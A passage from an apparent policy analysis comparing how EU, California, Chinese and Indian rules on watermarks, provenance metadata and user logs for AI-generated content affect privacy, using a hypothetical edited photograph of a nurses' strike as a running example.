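Measure 1.1.2 requires a watermark that is difficult to separate from the content, but it does not limit what information the watermark may carry. A provider could hide an account number in the watermark without breaching the measure, though the provider would still need a legal basis under the GDPR. The second draft required a watermark, where feasible, that software could detect from a fragment of the content, "to protect user privacy". The final watermarking measure does not mention privacy. Elsewhere, the code keeps a related requirement that detection must still work if someone has blurred the faces in a picture before submitting it.

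Measure 1.1.3 makes fingerprinting and logging optional. The first draft required them "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A signatory that uses them must limit them to output data, protect journalists' sources, and give users control over what it logs and how long it keeps the data. It must delete logs of output once they have served their purpose. The drafters add that the measure is not a general commitment to keep prompts.

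These limits cover only logs that help a provider recognise its own output. A provider may have a separate log for billing or security that connects accounts to requests, and measure 1.1.3 does not regulate it.

Logging text is riskier because the code defines logging as verbatim recording. A copy of everything a chatbot wrote will include answers about users' illnesses and divorces, and some will identify people even without an account name. A fraudster could use the control over logging to avoid leaving a copy, but the provider would still have to mark the output.

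Signatories must also offer a detector, usually free of charge. If users have to upload a file to it, signatories must delete the file immediately after the check, but they may keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time to prevent abuse.

### What WITNESS asked for and what it got

The code's privacy wording on metadata came late. WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency* (2026) criticised the first draft, from December 2025, for not mentioning privacy. It warned that persistent identifiers could let others profile people and link their content across contexts. The second draft mentioned privacy in its measures on watermarks and logs, but not in its measure on signed metadata, which has the most room for names and locations.

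In April 2026 WITNESS sent the drafters a marked-up copy with its objections. It argued that companies could not rely on the GDPR alone, because what counts as personal data in signed metadata is "genuinely contested" and each signatory would decide differently. The Court of Justice's case law supports this concern, because it allows the same serial number to be personal data for one company but not for another. WITNESS also expected countries without an equivalent of the GDPR to copy the code, including its gaps.

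WITNESS had three main requests. By default, metadata should contain no identifying information except what is strictly necessary or what the user has chosen to include. Signatories should be free to remove personal information from existing records if the person concerned asks, or if the record does not need it. Finally, the code should distinguish system provenance data, which describe tools, models and operations, from personal provenance data, which link content to individuals, source files or identifying circumstances. WITNESS wanted system data to be compulsory and personal data optional. California law has drawn this distinction since 2024.

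| Request | Final code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No identifying information by default | Recommends richer metadata without "privacy-sensitive" information | Partly met |
| Exceptions only for necessity or the user's choice | Names both exceptions and requires compliance with data protection law | Largely met |
| Control over personal information for data controllers and rights-holders | No such rule for metadata | Not met |
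| Express permission to remove personal information | No such exception | Not met |
| Compulsory system provenance | Only the AI flag, signature and time stamp are compulsory | Mostly not met |
| Separate definitions of system and personal provenance | One definition of "provenance information", but a recommended separate place for private data | Partly met |

The code only partly meets the first request. Signatories "are encouraged to implement richer metadata", without privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information. Since "encouraged" means voluntary, this is advice on how to write a fuller record and doesn't prohibit including such information. The next sentence uses "will", but it only requires private information to comply with data protection law, which companies have to obey anyway.

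The exception for the user's choice also seems to contain a mistake. It covers information included at the request of an "end-user", which the code's glossary defines as someone exposed to the content. Read literally, the exception would allow the photographer's name to go into the file at a newspaper reader's request. The drafters presumably meant the photographer, whom the glossary calls a "user".

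The advice on business-sensitive information is also hard to reconcile with measure 1.3, which encourages an AI supplier to put its name in the metadata even if its customer would rather keep the supplier's name confidential.

The final code dropped the second draft's requirement that the metadata contain an identifier that a watermark or fingerprint could refer to. That identifier might have led back to an account in the provider's records, so dropping the requirement may have helped privacy more than the new wording did. WITNESS did not list this change among its April requests. C2PA software may still write the identifier.

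### A separate place for private information

If a record contains private information, the code encourages signatories to put that information in "a metadata placeholder separate from the AI transparency metadata", but it does not specify a format. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, believes that only C2PA currently satisfies the requirement for signed metadata. IPTC also interprets the placeholder as CAWG's metadata assertion, a part of the C2PA manifest where publishers can put captions, credits and similar details.

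The strike photograph's manifest could therefore put the AI flag in one assertion and the photographer's name in another, so that software could later redact the name and keep the flag.

Anyone with the file can read both assertions, so separating the information does not hide it. Measure 2.3 could make the name easier to find. It requires signatories to include any additional information from the metadata or watermark in their detection results, and it has no exception for the placeholder. A reader who only wanted to know whether AI had altered the strike photograph might also get the photographer's name.

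The code encourages signatories to consider tiered access to detailed results, but its stated reason is to avoid confusing the public, not to protect privacy. The GDPR still applies, and a careful provider would show the AI flag and leave out the name. The next version of the code should make that explicit.

### When the existing metadata names someone

Measure 1.2 covers pictures that already carry a mark when they enter a signatory's AI system. The signatory must keep the existing "metadata markings" and must not intentionally alter or remove them, as far as technically feasible. Otherwise, anyone could remove an AI flag by passing a picture through a second AI tool.

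In the version that WITNESS marked up, the duty covered "existing metadata", which would have included names and coordinates. WITNESS objected that a company removing personal information to protect someone would technically be in breach. It proposed an exception for personal information but no other provenance data.

The final code does not include this exception, but the word "markings" reduces the problem. The glossary defines marking as adding a marker to AI-generated or manipulated content to help people detect it. When the photographer first opens her picture in the editing program, it is an ordinary photograph, so the location her phone recorded is not a marking. The program can therefore drop the coordinates without breaching measure 1.2.

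Suppose the program marks the AI edit with a flag and, at her request, adds her name. She later receives threats and asks for her name to be removed. The newspaper then uses another signatory's AI tool to extend the sky for a magazine cover. If the name is in a separate placeholder, the tool can delete it and keep the flag. But if the tool can only keep or discard the whole record, its provider must choose between exposing her and removing a marking. The glossary gives "digitally signed metadata" as an example of a marking, so the provider might conclude that it has to preserve everything the signature covers.

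That conclusion would probably be wrong. A voluntary code cannot override her erasure rights under the GDPR. Measure 1.2 also allows changes for "specific legitimate processing, such as for security audits and research purposes". The words "such as" mean that other reasons can qualify, and complying with a valid erasure request surely does. It is less clear whether a company may remove a name on its own initiative because the record does not need it. The GDPR's minimisation principle favours removal, but WITNESS wanted express permission so that companies would not have to work this out for themselves.

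The measure may cause more trouble for users than for companies. Signatories must prohibit users from intentionally removing metadata markings, usually in their terms of service, with the same exceptions for legitimate purposes. Providers of open-source systems only have to alert users that leaving the markings in place is good practice. Many people protect themselves by deleting all the metadata from a picture before they post it, because this is simple and they can't miss anything. An activist who does this to an AI-edited picture also removes the AI marking, and may break the provider's terms.

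A provider could solve this with an export button that removes names, locations and device details but keeps the flag. The code would allow such a button, since it bans only tools whose purpose is to circumvent the markings.

### Should the fuller record be compulsory?

WITNESS (2026) welcomed the final code as progress but complained mainly that the most useful information remained optional. A picture can count as marked even if its viewers learn almost nothing about where it came from or what someone changed. WITNESS had argued in April that the drafters were sacrificing transparency about systems to avoid a privacy risk that came from data about people. Companies could disclose the tools and operations while leaving people out of the record.

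The code's own rules for labels support this argument. They encourage deployers to tell the public what AI has changed, for example that it has altered a face. In user tests of the EU's new AI icon, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. But a newspaper that receives a picture from a freelancer may know only what the metadata records. If the provider recorded nothing beyond the flag, the newspaper cannot pass on any details.

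The legal case for keeping the fuller record optional is strong. The Commission's guidelines confirm that Article 50(2) does not require a full provenance chain, and the drafters explained in March that they had made the measures that went beyond the Act voluntary. A compulsory history of tools and edits might be useful, but it would have been hard to reconcile with that approach.

The compliance burden and immature technology are further reasons. The second draft aimed to reduce that burden, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026), and about half of the organisations that had signed by the end of July were small or recent companies. The drafters also acknowledge that metadata standards need more work before they can provide richer information.

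System data can also create privacy risks. WITNESS's definition includes the sequence of tools and operations, and an unusual sequence, together with exact times, might single out one photographer as effectively as the model of her phone. Recording only the type of operation carries much less risk. Thousands of people remove objects from pictures every day, so a field containing only "object removal" identifies almost nobody, and it gives readers of the strike photograph the information they are most likely to want. There is a good case for making that field compulsory without requiring the whole sequence, though this might need a change to the Act.

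The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, and WITNESS intends to press for compulsory provenance in the next version.

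## California's split between system data and personal data

California law already contained a version of the distinction between system data and personal data that WITNESS wanted in the European code. The California AI Transparency Act makes AI companies disclose which system produced an image, video or recording, and limits what their public checking tools may reveal about people. This protection is weaker than it first appears, because the Act does not stop a company from writing a user's name into the file, where other software can read it, and it requires the file to include an identifier that may lead to the user's account.

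### A law amended before and after it began

The Act began as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) and was due to start on 1 January 2026. The Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and phones. The new date matched the EU's. State Senator Josh Becker called this unprecedented coordination between the two governments, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*.

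The original rules for AI companies, set by SB 942, lasted less than two months. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote them with immediate effect, and AB 2713, which revised the platform rules before they start in January 2027. SB 942 had covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California (CalMatters, 2026). The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) explains that the change brings in people who download and modify open-source systems.

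The disclosure rules cover images, video and audio, but not text. Unlike the EU's AI Act, they don't require people who use AI in their work to label the results, so neither the photographer at the nurses' strike nor her newspaper would have to do anything.

### The compulsory fields

Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content, as far as technically feasible. SB 942 required the first four fields below, and SB 1000 added the other two.

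| Field | Purpose | What it may reveal about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name | Showing which system was involved | The developer, if the provider is one person |
| System's name and version | Showing which system was involved | Usually nothing |
| Time and date of creation or alteration | Supporting a claim about time | Which request in the provider's log produced the content |
| Unique identifier | Finding a fuller record, or the person responsible | The user's account, if the provider stores the link |
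| Whether the system created or altered the content | Showing that AI was involved | That a credited author used AI |
| From 2029, whether the system is mainly assistive technology | Explaining why AI was involved | Possibly that the speaker has a disability |

The Act does not explain the purpose of the identifier. Providers may convey the required information through a link to a permanent web page, and an identifier could help software find the right entry on that page. Finding an entry does not require linking the identifier to an account, as tracing a user would.

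For the strike photograph, the disclosure would show that a named version of a named program altered the picture at a certain time. It would not have to include the photographer's name, her location, her prompt or a description of the man she erased. California's list is still longer than the compulsory part of the EU code, which covers only the AI flag, a signature and a time stamp. In a statement in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the code's working group on marking described the two sets of rules as aligned. They share a general aim, but a company that records only the European minimum will not meet California's requirements.

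California is also clearer now about altered pictures. SB 942 required the disclosure in "AI-generated" content, so one could argue that a real photograph with a person removed did not need it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the duty now extends to content that a system altered, except by minor modifications. The listed exceptions include cropping, sharpening and changes to colour, but not removing a person.

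The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. This makes sense for the AI flag, but it also applies to the identifier, so a user who later regrets being traceable cannot easily remove it. She may legally try, because the ban on stripping disclosures applies to large platforms, and a photographer who removes the metadata from her own picture does not violate the Act. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the new legislation as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark", which is broader than the rule.

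### The two definitions

To count as system provenance data under the Act, data must be "not reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user". They must also either describe the kind of device, system or service that produced the content or relate to whether the content is authentic.

SB 942 defined personal provenance data as provenance data that contain personal information or unique information about a device, system or service that is reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user. AB 853 then excluded anything inside a digital signature from that definition.

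SB 1000 kept the term "system provenance data" but deleted "personal provenance data" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2026). The rules on disclosure tools now refer to "personal information", a term from the state's general consumer privacy law. That term broadly means information that identifies a particular consumer or household, or could reasonably be linked to one.

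Most data that was personal under the old definition still is, but some data may now fall into neither category. The consumer privacy law protects California residents, so on a literal reading the serial number of a Canadian's camera is not personal information. It is not system data either, because someone can link it to a user. The privacy law also excludes much information that is already public, and a provider might argue that this covers a name in the metadata of a published picture. Courts may reject these readings, but the old definition left less room for them.

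### What the public tool may show and keep

Each provider must either offer a free tool that lets people check whether its system created or altered a file, or direct them to another company's tool that meets the same requirements. SB 942 called it an AI detection tool and SB 1000 calls it a disclosure verification tool. Under both versions, the tool must show any system provenance data it finds.

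SB 942 prohibited the detection tool from showing any personal provenance data, even for photographers who wanted credit. SB 1000 allows it to show personal information if the user concerned expressly consented to including it in the content. The provider must first tell the user what the tool may show and warn her that she cannot retract the information from copies already in circulation. The warning is realistic, though a user in the EU would also have a right to withdraw her consent and ask for erasure.

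These limits apply only to the provider's checking tool or the one it recommends, not to independent C2PA software. California regulates what that tool may display, but largely lets the provider and the user decide what the file contains.

The Act also protects people who submit files. Under SB 942, a provider could not collect personal information from the tool's users, except the contact details of those who gave feedback and agreed to be contacted. It could not keep submitted content longer than necessary to comply with the tool rules, or keep any personal provenance data from that content.

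SB 1000 replaced these rules with a single limit on personal information, whether it comes from the user or the submitted file. The provider may not collect, use, keep, sell or share such information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act, except to contact users who have opted in. This improves on the old text by covering use and sale, but SB 1000 also removed the separate limit on keeping submitted content. If a journalist checks a leaked picture of an unreleased product that shows no people, the Act no longer clearly requires the provider to delete it.

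TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted looser rules and told the Assembly committee that the bill restricted operational data companies need to maintain and improve their tools. This objection has some merit, because a company that keeps no failed examples will find it harder to learn what its tool misses. The legislature left providers to rely on user feedback.

### Testing the line

A camera's serial number was personal data under SB 942 and normally still is. System data include the type of device, but a serial number identifies one device, and anyone with sales or repair records can probably find its owner. The serial number of a camera shared by 20 people in a newsroom may be different, because it does not identify a particular user.

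A precise time is usually system data. The time of an edit identifies nobody on a service that handles thousands of requests a minute, but if a small service has only one customer online, a time to the second could identify that customer to anyone who has the log. The Act does not specify whether to judge each field alone or in combination with other information, or how precise the time must be. A time rounded to the minute would seem to satisfy it.

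The unique identifier is the hardest required field to classify, because the Act does not specify who must be able to associate it with a user for it to count as personal data. If it is enough that the provider can do so from its log, the identifier is personal data, and the provider must embed it in the file but its tool must not display it without consent. If the identifier is personal only when ordinary readers can associate it with a user, it is system data and the tool must display it.

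The wording favours the first reading, since the provider can link the identifier to a user in seconds. But the legislature listed the identifier among facts about the system, which suggests that it did not consider the identifier personal. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem by considering what each holder of the data could find out, but the California text contains no such rule. A provider can largely avoid the question by generating a new random identifier for each file and not storing it with an account, since the Act does not require a record of who made each file.

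A one-person provider was unlikely when the Act covered only systems with a million users. Now a student who modifies an open-source image generator and puts it online is a provider, and must include the provider's name in every picture. The name describes the service and does not point to a user, so it looks like system data, which the tool must show. But it also identifies a living person, so it is personal information, which the tool must not show. The consent exception does not clearly help, because it refers to a "user". The specific duty to name the provider should probably prevail, but the Act does not settle whether a trading name would be enough.

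System data and personal data can also overlap when a record describes someone who appears in a picture. System data exclude information that can be associated with a user, but the person pictured may not be a user. A note in the edit list that describes or names that person relates to the picture's authenticity, so it could fit the definition of system data. If the note identifies the person, it is also personal information. The ban on displaying it should then take precedence, because the person has not consented.

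Some people who cannot speak because of conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy use AI voices. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, warned the Assembly committee that marking their speech as AI-generated could disclose their disability. It proposed exempting audio-based assistive technology, but Becker feared that bad actors would exploit an exemption. As a compromise, the Act exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029, with a $50,000 penalty for providers who falsely claim that status. From 2029, the disclosure must identify such systems as assistive. That label describes only a type of system and could not identify a stranger, but on a voice message from a known speaker it reveals something sensitive about that person. The definition of system data also does not clearly deal with this case.

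### Platforms and cameras

From 1 January 2027, the platform rules apply to social media, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines that had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), these platforms must detect provenance data in widely adopted formats. They must let users inspect the system data and see whether the provenance data identify content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI or captured by a device. As far as technically feasible, platforms must not knowingly strip system data or digital signatures.

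A platform may still remove personal fields. The ban on stripping does not mention them, and AB 2713 adds that the detection and display duties do not require a platform to "maintain, display, or allow a user to download personal information". Earlier versions of the bill on CalMatters show that the legislature added this sentence during discussion. The sentence permits removal but does not require it, so a platform could leave the photographer's coordinates in the file and display them without breaching the Act, although the AI provider's own tool could not show them without her consent.

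From January, platforms that now delete all metadata from uploads will have to separate the fields, and signatures will make this difficult. The Act defines a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the signed information. If a photographer signs in her own name, the platform must not strip her signature, and the sentence about personal information does not apply to that ban. Deleting another signed field could also make the signature fail verification, and the Act does not settle whether this counts as stripping it.

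AB 2713 also changed how users can download the data. AB 853 had let platforms offer a copy of the content with its system data attached, but copyright owners worried about piracy, according to an April 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Platforms can now offer the provenance data alone, in a format that people cannot easily attach to an unrelated picture.

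From the same date, sites that distribute AI models must not knowingly offer a system that does not place the required disclosures.

The camera rules are better designed for privacy. They start on 1 January 2028 and apply to cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from that date. These devices must by default embed a hidden disclosure containing the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. The Act also describes the disclosure as an option for the user, so users can presumably switch it off. The disclosure doesn't have to include a serial number, unique identifier or location. The strike photographer's phone could therefore comply without recording which hospital she was standing outside, although manufacturers may add more information.

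### Enforcement and free speech

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and every day counts as a separate violation. Only the state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, so a user whose name a tool exposes cannot bring a case under the Act. About two weeks after the start date, *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) drew attention to detection tools that companies had not provided. SB 1000 ended any earlier suit over conduct that the revised Act allows. There seem to be no reports so far of an enforcement action or a constitutional challenge to the Act.

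A challenge would probably rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. NetChoice, a technology trade group, is already making this argument against a California law that requires mental health warnings on social media. According to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*, the group argues that the state cannot force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. An AI company could also object to attaching a state-mandated message to every picture. An artist might have a better claim, because the picture is her expression and the message is meant to be permanent.

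The state would reply that the message contains only facts about a product. In *Zauderer* (1985), the US Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised to disclose that clients might owe costs. It accepted compulsory disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. California has defended its separate law on training data in a similar way, telling a federal appeals court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A lower court had already refused xAI's request to block that law.

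This defence has limits. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres that California had required to advertise state services including abortion, which the Court considered a controversial topic. But the name and version of an image generator are much closer to the lawyers' costs than to abortion or a disputed warning about mental health. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that courts have also blocked two California laws on election deepfakes. Those laws restricted or removed content, whereas the Transparency Act leaves it online.

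The burden on companies may be a more promising objection. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, TechNet and another trade group opposed AB 853 because they considered provenance and watermarking technology too immature for prescriptive rules. That argument would now be stronger coming from the student with a modified image generator than from Google. Becker answers that current provenance standards cost little compared with developing a model, but this is less persuasive for someone who only modified one.

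The state would have much more trouble defending a requirement to name the user. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets after Ohio fined a woman for distributing unsigned ones against a school tax. Someone who makes an AI image to mock a governor has a similar interest in staying anonymous. California avoids most of this problem by requiring data about the system and leaving names optional. A rule that forced providers to keep records linking each unique identifier to an account would bring the problem back.

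## China's labelling rules: content numbers and user logs

China comes close to having such a rule. Since 1 September 2025 it has required companies to put a hidden label in AI-generated files, containing the company's name or code and a number for each piece of content. The label does not name the user, but AI companies must also verify their users' identities and keep logs, so the authorities can often trace the number to a person. If a user wants a copy without a visible AI label, the company must keep an extra record for at least six months.

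### The seven fields

The duties come from the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with three other authorities, including the Ministry of Public Security. A compulsory national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), sets the format.

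AI content that might confuse or mislead the public needs a visible or audible label. On a picture, this means words such as "AI-generated" along an edge or in a corner, in letters at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side. Files also need a hidden metadata label with seven fields.

| Field | Contents | Whom it could identify |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if someone suspects it is | Nobody on its own |
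| ContentProducer | Name or code of the AI provider | The provider, which may be one person |
| ProduceID | The provider's unique number for the content | The user, through the provider's records |
| ReservedCode1 | Security data the provider may add, such as a signature | Depends on what the provider stores |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes the content | The platform |
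| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content | Whoever posted it, through the platform's records |
| ReservedCode2 | Security data the platform may add | Depends on what the platform stores |

For the photograph of the nurses' strike, the label would contain a 1, the code of the editing program's maker and a content number. It would not contain the photographer's name, location or prompt, or the time of the edit, which California requires. In this respect the Chinese file is more private than the Californian one, but it is also less informative, because the standard has no separate value for altered content.

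The standard allows an individual to be a provider, so someone who runs a small image service alone might have to put their name in every file. The alternative is a code, which hides the provider's identity only from people who cannot look it up. China's cybersecurity standards committee adopted rules for these codes in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* (2025).

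### From the number to a person

A member of the public learns little from the content number, except that two files with the same number are probably copies of the same output. But the standard requires only that the number be unique and doesn't require it to be random. A provider could therefore build it from the user's account number, which would let readers tell which pictures came from the same user.

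Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for generating or editing content with AI, have required providers to keep logs of ordinary output, labelled or not. The labelling measures do not expressly require providers to store each content number with an account, but a provider that logs both can use the number to find the account.

An authority with access to the provider's records can do the same. Article 12 of the measures directs companies to share label information to help prevent and combat crime, and China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state security agencies with investigations. An officer who has the strike photograph can read the provider's code in the metadata, give the provider the content number and ask for the account.

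Real-name registration links each account to a person. Article 9 of the deep-synthesis rules, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, requires providers to verify users' real identities by mobile number, identity card, company registration code or a national online identity service. A mobile number is enough because Chinese phone companies must register their customers' identities. The national service, which started in July 2025, can confirm a user's identity without giving the provider the user's name. This protects users if someone steals the provider's database, but it does not protect them from the state, which runs the service.

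Police could trace people before content numbers existed. In March 2025, almost six months before the labels became compulsory, a user named Xu used an app's AI feature to write a false story about a celebrity's gambling losses. Police announced their findings four days later, and Xu received eight days' detention, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. The number should help most when a file has been shared many times and nobody knows who made it.

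A content number is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The standard suggests storing a digital signature in the first reserved field but does not require one. Without a signature, anyone can replace the content number in the metadata with another, which might lead the police to an innocent user. An investigator should at least check whether the provider's log entry matches the picture. Anyone can also delete the metadata. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks, which are harder to remove and can also trace content to a user.

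### Asking for a copy without a visible label

Under Article 9 of the labelling measures, a provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it, but does not have to agree. The user agreement must make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling the content and for how it is used. The provider must also keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months.

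The Chinese text, which Geopolitechs reproduces, expressly includes information about the recipient. The English version in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) mentions only "relevant logs", so a reader who relied on the English would miss the part that most affects privacy.

The exemption covers only the visible label, and the hidden one stays in the file. Users must still declare the content as AI-generated and add a visible label before they publish it. A CAC official said the exemption responds to practical uses and the needs of industry. A film studio, for instance, may not want words in the corner of a shot it is still editing.

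Suppose the strike photographer works in China and asks for an unlabelled copy. Her newspaper receives a picture with no visible sign of AI and no name in the metadata, but the maker of the editing program has a record that she received it. The information that identifies her is now in a log that only the company and the authorities can consult, instead of in the file, where every reader could find it.

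As in the safer design for European records, the photographer's name is on a server instead of in the file. But in China the company must keep the record for at least six months, even if she asks for it to be deleted. Keeping her name out of the file protects her from strangers, but not from the hospital's friends in local government.

An officer could also use the log to ask a provider for everyone who requested unlabelled content in a given month, without having a suspicious picture to start from. Most of those people will have had ordinary reasons, and the measures do not limit such searches.

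One argument for keeping some record is that someone with an unlabelled fake can deceive people more easily. But the hidden label already lets a provider match a file to its records. If a fraudster deletes that label, a list of recipients does not show which of them made the picture, unless the provider also kept a copy or a fingerprint. The recipient log is therefore least useful for tracing files whose labels have been deleted, which are the cases where the police most need help. It may still deter people who know it exists.

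### Platforms read the label and add their own

Platforms that distribute content must check its metadata for a hidden label and put a notice next to the content. If the hidden label identifies the content as AI-generated, the notice must do so too. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the notice warns that it may be. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

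In all three cases the platform must add its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. The platform's number leads to whoever posted the picture, so it can identify a different person from the provider's number, which leads to whoever made it. That person may never have used AI. If a platform wrongly suspects a genuine photograph of the strike of being AI-generated, it must add a number traceable to the photographer's account.

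A file may contain only one hidden label, and the label keeps only the latest platform's details. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, explains that recording every platform would make tracing more effective but would cost companies more in transmission, storage and processing. The limit also protects privacy, because a picture that has passed through five platforms does not carry a history of who shared it, though the platforms may still have that history in their own logs.

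Article 10 bans "maliciously" deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, and bans offering tools for that purpose. The measures do not define malice. An activist who strips all the metadata from a picture to protect a source could argue that this was not malicious, but would be taking a risk.

### What the privacy law limits

China's Personal Information Protection Law applies to these records. It covers information related to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymised information, and it requires a necessary and justified reason for processing (China Daily's translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). A content number that a provider can link to an account should therefore count as personal information, at least for the provider.

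The law also limits collection to the minimum the purpose requires. This limit matters because Article 9 of the labelling measures does not specify what "recipient information" includes. An account number and a date would probably be enough to show who received an unlabelled picture. A provider that also logged the user's prompts and face scans would struggle to show that it needed them, and it could not simply reuse the log for advertising.

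How long providers may keep the logs is less clear. Companies may keep personal information only for the shortest time necessary, unless a law or a State Council administrative regulation provides otherwise. The labelling measures are neither, and CAC officials describe them as a "normative document". The Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, which probably covers most of what providers record. The labelling measures set no deadline for deleting logs after six months, so a provider that keeps them longer has to justify doing so under the privacy law.

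These limits restrain companies more than they restrain the state. The privacy law confines government bodies to what their legal duties require, but those duties include investigating crime and online rumours. The CAC also coordinates enforcement of the privacy law, so the agency that wrote the logging rule has the leading role in deciding whether the logs are excessive.

### The official reasons and the objections

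CAC officials say the rules establish what AI generated, who generated it and where it came from. The hidden label can identify who generated the content only by naming a company, so finding the person behind it requires the logs. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, says the measures' purposes include stopping false information and creating the conditions for further tracing.

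Fake content has already caused harm. During an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, people widely shared an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble. A few months earlier, fake recordings of Lei Jun, head of the electronics company Xiaomi, had drawn more than 120 million views. In them, he seemed to insult people and complain about traffic. Yu adds that labels help courts identify forgeries and stop fraudulent refund claims in online shopping.

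A visible label deals with much of this without identifying anyone, because people who know the child is not real will not pass the picture on as news. Refund fraud is a better argument for tracing, since the shop needs to know who cheated it, although it normally knows which customer sent the picture.

Chinese legal scholars have criticised the measures on other grounds. *Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations* finds that they give overlapping duties to different companies, set uneven standards and provide no remedies. It calls for principles on handling incorrect labels. Under the measures, the photographer whose genuine picture a platform marked as suspected would have no procedure for correcting the label or removing the platform's number. A lawyer quoted anonymously by Geopolitechs said that metadata and watermarking techniques are still under development, and that their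 effectiveness, interoperability and resistance to tampering may affect how the measures work in practice and how responsibility is divided.

The strongest privacy criticism concerns real-name registration. When the government proposed the national online identity service in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared it to installing a monitor on everyone's online behaviour. Her objection also applies to the labels, because a content number can be traced to a person only if someone has recorded who holds the account.

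### Enforcement so far

Companies have complied on a large scale. By early 2026 the main AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, according to Yu, and platforms had added notices to more than 220 million.

The CAC has also punished people and companies that did not comply. *China TMT*, the law firm Bird & Bird's review of late 2025, lists missing hidden labels as well as missing visible ones among the regulator's targets. *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (TechNode, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the authorities announced they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes this as the first major enforcement action disclosed under the labelling rules.

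In April the CAC turned to the companies that make the tools, warning and penalising those responsible for three ByteDance services that had not labelled content effectively, Reuters reported. One of the services was Jianying, the video-editing app called CapCut abroad. Reuters did not specify the penalties.

Later totals are larger but cover much more than labelling violations. In July the CAC reported removing more than six million items in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, according to iFeng's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). Its targets included missing labels, unregistered models and the poisoning of training data. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives a September figure of 5.61 million items and 49,000 accounts, mainly for false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to minors. The reported cases concern missing labels and harmful content,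 and none seems to involve a provider that kept too few or too many logs.

### India's permanent identifier

India also requires an identifier, under amendments to its Information Technology Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create or alter realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the results and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that includes a unique identifier. Its stated purpose is to identify the service's computer system, not the user.

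India is stricter than China about removing labels. Its services must not let anyone alter, hide or remove the label, the metadata or the identifier. India has no equivalent of the Chinese procedure for getting an unlabelled copy, so it has no special list of people who asked for one. The amendments also do not require AI services to verify their users' legal names.

Indian users are still not anonymous. Services must warn them that if they break the rules, their identity may be disclosed to a victim who complains, where the law allows it. Under an older rule, a service that collects registration details must keep them for 180 days after a user closes the account. If the service can connect the identifier to those details, a victim of a deepfake may be able to learn who made it. China's measures provide for sharing label information to fight crime, but give victims no way to obtain a name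 themselves.

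## Public summaries of training data

A provenance record describes one picture or recording. The EU and California also require developers to publish a summary of the data used to train the model itself, which could expose the people whose posts, photographs and conversations the developer collected. The summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic have published identify nobody in the data, but people can learn very little from them about whether a company trained on their data. The companies could add much of the missing detail without exposing anyone, though some of it would carry that risk.

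### What the EU template asks for

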